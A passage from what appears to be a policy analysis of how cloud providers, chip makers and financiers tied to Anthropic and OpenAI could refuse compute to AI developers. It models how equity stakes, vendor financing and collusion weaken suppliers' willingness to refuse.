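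In return, Anthropic gets a large amount of computing capacity, which is usually measured by the electricity the data centres draw. Amazon has agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Google and Broadcom have agreed to supply another 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, according to a funding announcement that GIC, an Anthropic investor, republished. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner.

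The Amazon deal also involves joint engineering. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and its commitment covers the next two generations, with an option on later ones. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, credited the deal to progress the companies had "made together on custom silicon". This joint work makes it harder for Anthropic to leave, because engineers have to rewrite and retune software before it runs well on another kind of chip. Anthropic reduces its dependence on Amazon's chips by also using other kinds, including Google's TPUs.

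Anthropic has few ways out of its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), it can end any of them if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. It can also cancel certain parts of the Microsoft order if Microsoft fails to deliver them. A supplier that withheld compute without valid contractual grounds might be in material breach, and Anthropic could then cancel the rest of its commitment to that supplier.

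The clause of most interest for divided authority, which sets out when the supplier may cut off a customer's service, is not public. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer that breaks their acceptable-use rules, but a customer spending $110 billion can negotiate its own terms. Rijo's list of the contracts that Anthropic published includes financing agreements with AWS and Google and a lease for chips, but no cloud service agreement.

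Suppliers can also withhold compute for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, including rival labs they have invested in.

### Selling Claude through the clouds

Many businesses that use Anthropic's Claude models buy them through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company collects the customer's payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through these companies' marketplaces made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes.

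EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that sales through the clouds made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.28 billion. Over the first nine months of the year the share was 44 percent, so Anthropic's direct sales must have grown faster than its cloud sales over the summer. It is not yet clear whether this change will last.

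Resale gives a cloud company a second way to refuse. Even if Anthropic found replacement chips, a cloud company could stop offering Claude to its customers, and many of them might choose another model from the same marketplace instead of opening an account with Anthropic. A lab that lost close to half its revenue would struggle to pay for its compute. But this would punish Anthropic for an improper order only after the fact, and it would not stop a model already running on other hardware.

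The cloud companies also learn more about their partner through the marketplaces. Anthropic acknowledges that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and might use what they learn about its operations in competing products. Information about sales is less useful for judging whether an order is improper, because an improper order may never involve a customer.

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or reduce. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes created the deep conflicts regulators had worried about.

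In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments, mostly from Anthropic. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its holding.

### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Until 2026 Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon and Google were Anthropic's. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. At the $852 billion valuation that Particle News gives for OpenAI's funding round, the full amount would buy a little under 6 percent of the company.

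OpenAI said in turn that it planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, Foley reports. It also made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Because Microsoft still had exclusive rights of its own, it hinted that it might dispute the arrangement, but it did not go to court. The April amendment then gave OpenAI clear permission to sell through other clouds.

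The supply contract is larger than the investment. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of compute contracts between Amazon and the two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. If $110 billion of that is Anthropic's minimum, OpenAI's part is about $138 billion.

The other cloud companies have also expanded beyond their original partnerships. Google began renting compute to OpenAI in 2025. Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic and offers Claude on Azure. Microsoft, Google and several chip companies together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the time of the listing. All three cloud companies now supply both labs, and Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both or plan to.

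### Control, money and looser ties

No cloud company can appoint a majority of either lab's directors or dismiss its chief executive. Non-voting shares, revenue shares and marketplace fees earn a supplier more money when the lab does well, but give it no formal means of stopping an order. Google DeepMind's position is very different because it is part of Google.

The cloud companies get some control over the labs from contract terms that are less conspicuous than their shares. The most important is the supply of compute, because training stops without it. Conditions on financing and access to a marketplace add to the cloud companies' leverage, although they obtained these terms for commercial reasons and have kept most of the details secret. Microsoft's licence differs from the other terms because it may allow Microsoft to run OpenAI's models without asking OpenAI.

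Exclusivity has weakened more than any other tie between the cloud companies and the AI labs. Microsoft once supplied all of OpenAI's compute. By November 2026, AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI, with about a third ($250 billion) going to Microsoft and around $300 billion to Oracle. These are face values that include optional amounts, and some of the data centres do not exist yet, but they still show OpenAI moving away from a single supplier.

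This is a mixed result for divided authority. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft, so Microsoft has less influence over it and less reason to treat it as a subsidiary. But in 2022 Microsoft could have halted OpenAI's training by itself, whereas now OpenAI could move at least some of the work elsewhere. A refusal by Microsoft to supply computing power could still delay a training run by months, because rival cloud providers rarely have tens of thousands of linked chips idle.

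The spending commitments, the value of the stakes and the sums that pass through the marketplaces have all grown much larger since the FTC staff examined them. The main terms of the four relationships at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

| Term | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | About 27% | 14.6%; 23.6% if all notes convert | 13.4% | $50 billion planned |
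| Votes and board | No control of the board; observer seat given up in 2024 | No votes | No votes | Not public |
| Lab's spending commitment | $250 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | About $138 billion, by subtraction |
| Exclusivity | Ended in April 2026; new products still appear first on Azure | None; Amazon is the primary cloud and training partner | None | AWS is the only outside distributor of Frontier |
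| Revenue share or sales fee | Share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap | Fee on Claude sales through AWS | Fee on Claude sales through Google Cloud | Not public |
| Rights to IP | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Chips | Joint work on future chips | Joint work on Trainium; up to 5 gigawatts of capacity | 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, with Broadcom | 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
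| Resale of models | Yes, through Azure | Yes, through AWS | Yes, through Google Cloud | Yes, through AWS |

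## Chip makers that finance their customers

A chip maker could act as a further check on developers by refusing to sell the processors a new data centre needs. But the main sellers of AI chips now help customers pay for them. Nvidia buys shares in its customers, AMD has promised OpenAI some of its own stock, and Broadcom guarantees loans used to buy its chips. A chip maker that refuses one of these customers could therefore lose more than the sale.

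### Nvidia's stakes in labs and clouds

In November 2025 Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic received part of this money in its February 2026 funding round. In September 2025 Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI put Nvidia systems into service. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

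Nvidia also takes stakes in cloud companies and rents their unused computing capacity, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026). The best-known example is CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of chips from Nvidia, its main supplier. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. It had already agreed to pay, until 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else.

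### AMD's payment in stock

In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, announced a deal that could make OpenAI a part owner of AMD. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. The first stage depends on the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

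The warrant in effect gives OpenAI a discount in the form of AMD stock. If AMD refused to deliver, it would lose the order and probably some of its market value, since investors now expect those sales. If OpenAI earned all the shares and kept them, it would be one of AMD's largest shareholders.

### Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic

In June, Broadcom (2026), one of Google's partners on TPUs, announced a $35 billion deal to pay for more than a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic. The investment firm Apollo led the deal and set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that raised the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic.

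If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle can sell the chips. If the sale does not raise enough, Broadcom must repay most of the lenders in full (Quartz, 2026). One class of guaranteed notes pays 5.75 percent interest, while $4.5 billion of notes without the guarantee pay 8.5 percent. The unguaranteed notes are probably also repaid after the guaranteed ones, so the guarantee may not account for the whole difference.

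A second deal, for $63 billion, followed in October. Four financial firms are funding another vehicle to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom is backing an amount equal to the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first. These loans total about $43.5 billion, while the guarantee in the June deal covers at most $29 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The companies have not published the conditions under which Broadcom would have to pay in the October deal.

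Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the loan could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. The debt can convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could also become a part-owner.

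Outsiders can easily miss these ties. Broadcom's press release about the June deal named Anthropic, but its securities filing on the guarantee mentioned only "a customer", as capefearadvisors points out.

Nvidia has given a still larger guarantee, of up to $105 billion, for data centres that OpenAI will use in Ohio. The guarantee covers their value, not OpenAI's rent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia is also putting $1.5 billion into SB Energy to back a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

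### Following the money

Some of Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is likely to return to Nvidia as chip sales. When Nvidia offered its $10 billion, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft buys many of the chips it needs for this from Nvidia. If, for illustration, half of the $30 billion paid for Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would make $15 billion in sales, more than it invested, and still own its Anthropic shares.

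Critics call this circular financing. They worry that chip makers are paying for their own sales, and that demand will collapse when the financing stops. Most of Anthropic's money comes from other sources. The company had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion on hand by October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

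If a data centre operator cut Anthropic off, Nvidia would keep the money for chips it had already delivered, but it would lose future orders and its shares in Anthropic would be worth less. Broadcom has more at stake. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, and trend.at reports that Anthropic will account for around a third of its AI revenue that year, so roughly $38 billion of sales would come from Anthropic.

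Broadcom could also have to pay out on its guarantees, which together cover up to about $72.5 billion. The amount would depend on the value of the chips. If the vehicle in the June deal still owed $29 billion of guaranteed debt and sold the chips for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the remaining $9 billion. It would owe nothing if the chips sold for $30 billion.

If a single developer were cut off during a chip shortage, the guarantees might cost Broadcom little, because other companies would want the hardware. Google uses TPUs itself, and Meta has agreed to use them. The guarantees would cost far more if governments restricted large training runs across the industry, since every AI chip would lose value at once. Broadcom therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose a general slowdown, and some reason to object when anyone else refuses to supply Anthropic.

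Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. Anthropic was concerned that Broadcom might supply too little or charge too much. For dividing authority over AI, the danger is instead that Broadcom would keep supplying Anthropic when it should stop.

### The case for vendor finance

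Companies that sell expensive equipment have long financed their customers. Caterpillar and John Deere own finance companies that lend to people buying their machines. Buyers need a machine before they can earn money with it, and the manufacturer knows its resale value better than a bank does. On this view, Broadcom's financing of data centres is similar to a tractor maker's lending to farmers.

Chip makers' money can also help new cloud companies compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A young company with few assets would struggle to borrow billions of dollars without a backer like Nvidia. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, doubts that this has produced much independence. In 2025 it described CoreWeave as laden with debt and almost entirely dependent on large technology companies such as Microsoft. CoreWeave has since found other customers,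 including Anthropic, whose deal was reported at $6.8 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity could make it easier for CoreWeave to refuse a customer. A small cloud company with large debts can hardly afford to turn away a developer that fills its data centres, but the refusal would cost CoreWeave much less if Nvidia had to pay for the idle machines. However, Nvidia made the promise for commercial reasons, and the contract may not cover capacity that CoreWeave empties on purpose.

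A less encouraging precedent comes from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, an American maker of network equipment, lent heavily to Winstar, a young telephone company, and used the influence this gave it to press Winstar to buy equipment before it needed any. These purchases raised Lucent's reported sales. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and in 2009 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had held enough power over Winstar to count as an insider.

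Some financing arrangements expose the chip maker to more risk than others. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial firms announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing, in which the financiers would make their own judgment of the equipment's value, according to a Korean news report by 황 (2026), *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*. That would leave more of the risk with them and less with Nvidia. Broadcom is carrying more of the risk itself, and Campbell and Pau, in The Information, called its June guarantee a bigger gamble because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia. The rating agency Moody's has warned that the risk will grow if Broadcom does several such deals in a short time.

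### Control at sale and control during use

Even a chip maker with no financial ties to its customers would have only limited control. Its power lies mainly in the period before delivery, when it can decline an order, delay it or serve other buyers first, and in a shortage the customer may have no other supplier. But a chip can stay in service for five years or more, so the model that someone eventually misuses may not exist yet when the chip maker has to decide whether to ship.

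After delivery, the chip maker can withhold repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. This would hurt a developer over months or years but would not stop a model already running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no "kill switches" and argued that they never should, because hackers or hostile governments could also use the switches.

A data centre operator keeps its control for as long as the chips are running. It can close an account or disconnect a building within minutes, although its contract may forbid this. Some contracts leave the operator free to withdraw. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. SpaceX can therefore give notice on any day, while a chip maker can refuse a customer only when it places a new order.

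Leasing adds another party, the company that owns the chips. In Broadcom's June deal, Apollo's vehicle owns them, the data centre company Fluidstack houses them and Anthropic uses them. A finance company can usually take back leased equipment only when the customer breaks the terms of the lease, above all by missing payments. The owner therefore usually couldn't take back the chips just because a developer misused a model, as long as the developer kept paying its rent.

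| Party | What it can withhold | How soon a developer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New chips, repairs and software updates | Months or years |
| Leasing company | The chips themselves, usually after a default | Weeks or months, depending on the lease and the courts |
| Data centre operator | Power, network connections and accounts | Minutes, if the contract allows it |

### Custom chips

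Many of the largest buyers are trying to depend less on Nvidia by designing their own chips. A custom chip does a narrower range of work than Nvidia's processors, but it can do that work more cheaply. Google has TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium chips. Meta plans to install 3 gigawatts of its own chips, which it develops with Broadcom, by the end of 2028. It has ordered the first gigawatt for delivery starting in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Broadcom is also working with OpenAI, and The Information has reported that Anthropic and Samsung have held talks about manufacturing a custom chip.

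Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium and TPUs as well as Nvidia's processors (Anthropic 2026), so Nvidia could slow Anthropic down by refusing to sell to it, but could not stop it.

A cloud company or developer that designs its own chips no longer needs to buy finished ones from another company, but it still needs a factory and usually a design partner. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that networking is key to building large clusters, so a company with its own processors may still rely on Broadcom for the equipment that links thousands of them together.

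The effect on divided authority would be greatest if a developer owned its chips and ran them in a building it leased. Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts of data centre capacity in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery due in late 2027 and early 2028, capefearadvisors reports. If it filled such a site with its own chips and ran them with its own staff, no cloud company could close its account. The landlord might still be able to cut the power, but it would know far less than a cloud company about what the machines were doing.

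## How a stake changes a supplier's decision to refuse

Suppose a compute supplier learns that a developer is about to use its machines for something badly wrong. If the supplier refuses, it loses the developer's business. If it keeps supplying, it may later face a penalty, and a disaster could damage its own business. A stake in the developer adds to the potential losses from either choice, and a simple model shows by how much.

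### A model of the choice

The model is an original illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the supplier cares only about money. This is unfair to many of the people who would make the decision, but it shows how much money their scruples would have to outweigh. The supplier refuses when

qL + p(h + sDV) > m + sdV.

The left side is the expected cost of continuing to supply, and the right side is the cost of refusing.

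| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the developer | $965 billion |
| s | Supplier's share of the developer | 15% |
| d | Share of V lost because the supplier refuses | 10% |
| m | Profit margin the supplier loses by refusing | $3 billion |
| q | Chance that a court or regulator penalises wrongful supply | Varies |
| L | Size of the penalty | Varies |
| p | Chance that the developer's conduct ends in disaster for the public | Varies |
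| h | Supplier's other losses from a disaster, such as customers who leave | Varies |
| D | Share of V lost in a disaster | Varies |

The $965 billion value is from Anthropic's May funding round, which raised $65 billion (Anthropic 2026). A 15 percent share is close to what Amazon and Google each hold in the company. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, so $3 billion is roughly one year's profit on such a contract at a 27 percent margin. The 10 percent for d is a guess.

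Without a stake, refusing costs the supplier $3 billion. Refusing also lowers the developer's value by $96.5 billion, and a supplier with the stake bears 15 percent of that loss, or about $14.5 billion. Its total cost is then about $17.5 billion, nearly six times as much.

This result depends heavily on d, so a supplier with a stake loses most by refusing when its refusal would be most effective. Turning down a single job might lower the developer's value by only 1 percent, and the supplier would then lose about $4.4 billion in total. Cutting off a developer that has nowhere else to go might lower its value by 30 percent, and the supplier would then lose about $46 billion.

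The cost of refusing also rises with the developer's value, even if the two companies sign nothing new. Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). (The $1.5 trillion valuation at the lower offer price apparently included shares that Anthropic had not yet issued.) At $1.3 trillion, refusing would cost the supplier $22.5 billion.

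A government could try to offset the stake with a penalty for wrongful supply. Suppose the supplier expects a 20 percent chance of paying the penalty and ignores the possibility of disaster. A penalty of just over $15 billion would make an unconnected supplier refuse. For the supplier with the stake, the penalty would have to be more than $87 billion.

### When the stake favours refusal

If a disaster made the developer worthless (D = 100 percent), the supplier would lose a stake worth about $145 billion. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the expected loss is $29 billion, twice the $14.5 billion that the stake adds to the cost of refusing. The supplier then has a strong reason to step in, even if no regulator ever finds out what happened.

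Collecting the terms that contain s shows when this holds. The stake adds

sV(pD − d)

to the case for refusing, which is positive only if pD is greater than d. In the example, the chance of a ruinous disaster has to be above 10 percent. A larger stake pushes the supplier harder, but the size of the stake has no effect on the direction of the push.

A stake makes a supplier less cautious if it would otherwise have been cautious, and more cautious if it would otherwise have been careless. Penalties aside, if a disaster would cost the supplier $50 billion in other losses, it refuses once the chance of disaster passes 6 percent without a stake, but waits until about 9 percent with one. If its other losses would be only $20 billion, the stake lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 11 percent.

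The public would probably want the supplier to refuse at a much lower chance of disaster than any of these. At a 1 percent chance, the expected loss on the stake is about $1.4 billion, a tenth of what the stake adds to the cost of refusing. The worst kinds of misuse may well carry a small chance of enormous harm. Most of that harm would fall on people who own no part of either company, and the supplier's calculation leaves them out.

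### When misconduct would enrich the developer

In the cases so far, a disaster for the public has also been bad for the developer. But some misconduct would make the developer richer if it succeeded, which makes D negative. The extreme case is a successful seizure of political power. Korinek and Vipra point out that if models reached AGI, the market for them would be the whole economy. A developer that took control of that market by improper means could be worth far more than $965 billion.

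If success would double the developer's value, so that D is −100 percent, and the chance of success is 5 percent, the supplier's stake brings it an expected gain of about $7.2 billion from the misconduct. It would refuse only if its expected penalty and other losses exceeded $24.7 billion, compared with $3 billion for a supplier without a stake. The penalty would also become less likely as the plan became more likely to succeed, because people who control a government can usually control its prosecutors.

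One objection is that a supplier might gain nothing from a seizure of power. Someone who has taken over a country has little reason to honour the rights of outside shareholders, especially those without votes. If the supplier expects to lose its shares, D is positive for the supplier, and the stake gives it a reason to refuse.

The objection is convincing for an outright coup but much less so for smaller abuses that leave property rights intact. If a developer secretly sabotaged a rival, or helped a government stay in office in return for contracts, its shareholders would profit as long as nobody found out. A stake probably does the most harm in these cases.

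### Financial interest without votes

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but this doesn't change the formula, because a non-voting share loses as much value as a voting one when a refusal hurts the developer.

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes financial interest (a right to part of a company's profits) from corporate control (power over its decisions). The paper is about firms that own part of a competitor. A shop that owns 15 percent of a rival shop has less reason to cut its own prices, because it already gets some of the profit when customers buy from the rival. Financial interest therefore changes what the investor does, while control changes what the other company does. An investor with control but only a small share of the profits can do more damage than a full merger, because it can make the rival raise its prices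 while other shareholders bear most of the cost of the lost sales.

A supplier that has invested in a lab decides for itself whether to refuse it compute, so its financial interest affects the decision even if its shares carry no votes. Removing the votes keeps the supplier from running the lab, but the supplier would lose just as much money by refusing. Votes might help in one way, because a supplier with enough of them could stop an improper order from inside the lab and keep the machines running. However, the supplier would then have a say in command as well as provision, and the two powers would no longer be separate.

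The model also assumes that whoever decides on the refusal cares about the value of the stake. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, later cautioned that economists have not settled how ownership translates into control. He was writing about investors who own shares in several competing firms, but a supplier's stake might also not affect the decisions its staff make. The employee who suspends accounts for abuse may never think about the company's investments. But a supplier is unlikely to leave a $17.5 billion decision to that employee. The chief executive would probably make it, and would have to explain the loss to shareholders.

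### Collusion between a supervisor and the supervised

In the model, the supplier weighs its own profits and makes no bargain with the developer. Economists have also studied what happens when a supervisor colludes with the person being supervised at the expense of whoever relies on the supervisor. The classic analysis is Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published as a journal article in 1986.

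Tirole describes a factory owner who can see how many pieces a worker delivers but cannot tell in time which ones are faulty. The owner hires an engineer to test a sample. If the engineer earns a fixed salary and gets nothing from the worker, he has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on his reports. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. In the simplest version of the model, the owner then gains nothing from employing the engineer.

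The secret rewards are rarely cash, because cash is too easy to detect. Tirole's examples include workers who spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors that hire the civil servants they have dealt with. Rewards can also go to the company, as when it does poor work for the government and then receives an attractive new contract. Such understandings are easier to maintain in a long relationship, because each side expects to need the other again. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations move managers between jobs and pay outside consultants to collect information.

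In the case of AI, the public corresponds to the factory owner, the compute supplier to the engineer, and the developer to the worker. A ten-year supply contract gives the two companies many chances to do each other favours. Even without a corrupt agreement, the supplier can ask few questions in the hope of getting the next order.

An important difference is that a prospectus discloses many of the payments between suppliers and developers. In Tirole's model, an owner who can see every payment can set the engineer's and worker's pay accordingly. The public does not employ the supplier and has no pay to adjust, so disclosure helps only if a government is prepared to act on it.

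Tirole also identified a case in which collusion does no harm. A supervisor who receives all the gains and losses from the work, and does not mind the risk, has no reason to hide faults because he would bear the losses himself. This gives little support for letting suppliers own part of the developers they serve. The factory supervisor gains and loses exactly what the owner would have, but a supplier's shares follow the developer's profits, which are a poor measure of the public's interest when misconduct is profitable.

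Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, qualify this result by adding the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to look. A compute supplier could make a similar deal by promising not to inspect a customer's jobs. Most customers have good reasons to want such a promise, including protecting trade secrets and their users' privacy, so it would be hard to identify a customer who wanted to avoid oversight.

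In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that in a similar three-level model, collusion leaves the owner no worse off if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly meaning evidence the supervisor cannot make up. The amount of compute a developer has used could be hard information, particularly if the chips produced a tamper-proof record, but an opinion about what the developer intends could not. Collusion is therefore most dangerous when suppliers assess a developer's purpose, which they already find the hardest thing to judge.

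Organisations often respond to collusion by replacing the supervisor's judgement with fixed rules, as Tirole noted. A supervisor without discretion can't offer favours in exchange for something. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must refuse boarding to passengers who commit certain violations. A law could similarly forbid suppliers to provide compute for a large training run without a licence. A rule against improper purposes would be much harder to write, since someone would still have to decide which purposes were improper.

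### Dividing the supervisor's job

A government can divide the supervisor's discretion instead of removing it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when regulators might all be willing to do a company favours, splitting their tasks and sources of information can make it harder for the company to win them over.

*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) explains that when one regulator honestly reveals what he knows about a company, it becomes harder, or impossible, for a second regulator to collude with it. Information barriers between the two regulators also help prevent collusion, because it is difficult for either to strike an efficient bargain with the company without knowing what the other has found.

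Laffont and Martimort's model gives a stronger argument for divided authority than the earlier calculation with two consents, because it does not assume that each party refuses most improper orders. In the model, separation can help even when none of the regulators is especially honest. But such arguments assume that the separate regulators will not collude with each other, which Laffont calls a major weakness. If they collude perfectly, the result is the same as with a single regulator. Investments and shared information between a compute supplier and a lab bring them closer to that result.

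Separation helps only if each party's consent is necessary. Laffont's review compares requiring two decision makers to approve a proposal with letting either approve it alone. Using the figures from the two-consent calculation, an improper order passes 4 percent of the time if both must agree and 36 percent of the time if one is enough. A developer with two cloud suppliers needs only one of them to agree to any job that either could run alone.

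Laffont's formula also shows when requiring a second party's consent is worthwhile even though it blocks some proper orders. If each party wrongly refuses 5 percent of proper orders, and one order in a thousand is improper, a second consent is worthwhile only if the harm from an improper order is at least about 300 times the benefit of a proper one. The harm from an attempt to seize power would easily exceed that threshold, but the harm from most breaches of a cloud company's terms of service would not.

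*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) considers a different division, between an inspector who checks a dangerous business before any accident and an investigator who arrives afterwards. A single agency with both jobs deals with the company more often and can spread any favours over more occasions, which makes them easier to hide. If the jobs are separate, the inspector has to worry that the investigator will discover both the company's misconduct and the deal that covered it up. One of the paper's examples is Canada, where the Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes until concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board.

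For AI, the equivalent would be an outside body that investigated a supplier's conduct after serious misuse. It would raise q, the chance that the supplier is penalized for wrongful supply, without relying on the supplier's virtue. It would be of little use against a successful seizure of power, because the new rulers could close it.

### Ties that involve no shares

A supplier that owns no part of a developer can still depend on it. If s is zero, the supplier refuses when qL + ph is greater than m. Its ties to the developer can make m far larger than $3 billion and can also affect whether its staff raise the alarm.

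The ties between staff are the least visible. When two companies design chips together, their engineers may work side by side for years. Some become friends, or hope to move to the other company for better pay. Tirole counts affection and respect among the hidden rewards that bind a supervisor to the people he supervises. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they mostly sided with their employees. Moving engineers to other projects every year or two would loosen such bonds, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that a developer is doing something strange.

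Shared information has a similar drawback. A supplier that learns about a developer's plans only from the developer may accept a false account that a stranger would have questioned.

Chips fitted to one developer raise the cost of refusing more directly. Suppose a supplier earns $10 billion a year by renting a group of data centres to one lab. If the chips suit many customers, the supplier might find a new tenant at the same price after three months and lose $2.5 billion of revenue. If the chips work well only with the first lab's software, they might sit idle for a year and then rent for 60 percent of the old price. The supplier would lose $10 billion in the first year and $4 billion each year after that.

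Economists have usually seen long contracts as the way to protect a company that builds specialised equipment for one customer, since the company is at that customer's mercy once it has spent the money. Tirole accepts this but points out that the longer relationship also makes collusion easier. The developer becomes more dependent on its supplier too, so a refusal to supply would harm it more. Both companies then have good reason to prevent a refusal.

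Dependence on a single large customer can be more serious than any of this. The $3 billion in the example was one year's profit. If a refusal ended a ten-year contract worth $110 billion, and the supplier found no other use for the machines, it would lose $30 billion in profit at the same margin, well above the $17.5 billion that refusing cost the supplier with a stake. But in a severe chip shortage, the supplier could rent the machines to someone else within weeks and lose very little. Its independence therefore depends partly on demand for compute when it has to decide.

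A company as large as Amazon could survive a loss of $30 billion, but a much smaller loss might bankrupt a smaller cloud company. For example, a cloud company might have revenue of $10 billion a year, $6 billion of it from a single developer, and owe $7 billion a year in interest, electricity and rent. If it refuses to supply that developer and finds no replacement, its revenue falls to $4 billion and it cannot pay its creditors. They may then sell its data centres to a company that is willing to supply the developer. In that case, the refusal would have put the first company out of business and delayed the improper order by a few months.

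Penalties for wrongful supply do little to offset a supplier's financial reasons not to refuse. Hiriart and colleagues assume in their model that a company cannot pay more than it has, which is also true of a cloud company with large debts. If its net worth is $5 billion, a $20 billion penalty would cost its owners only $5 billion. They would lose the same amount if a refusal bankrupted the company, and that loss would be nearly certain, while the penalty might never be imposed. Such a supplier may be unable to afford to refuse the developer even if it owns no shares in it.

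## How suppliers have used their power over developers

Suppliers have seldom faced this choice in public. Three disputes since 2023 show how companies that supply AI developers behave when a lot is at stake. Sworn testimony and stock market filings now reveal details that the companies kept private at the time. Amazon and Microsoft have also each cut off a cloud customer that was not an AI developer, and these cases give some idea of when a supplier refuses service.

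### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it was OpenAI's only cloud provider and its largest investor. Earlier that year, Microsoft's president had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported.

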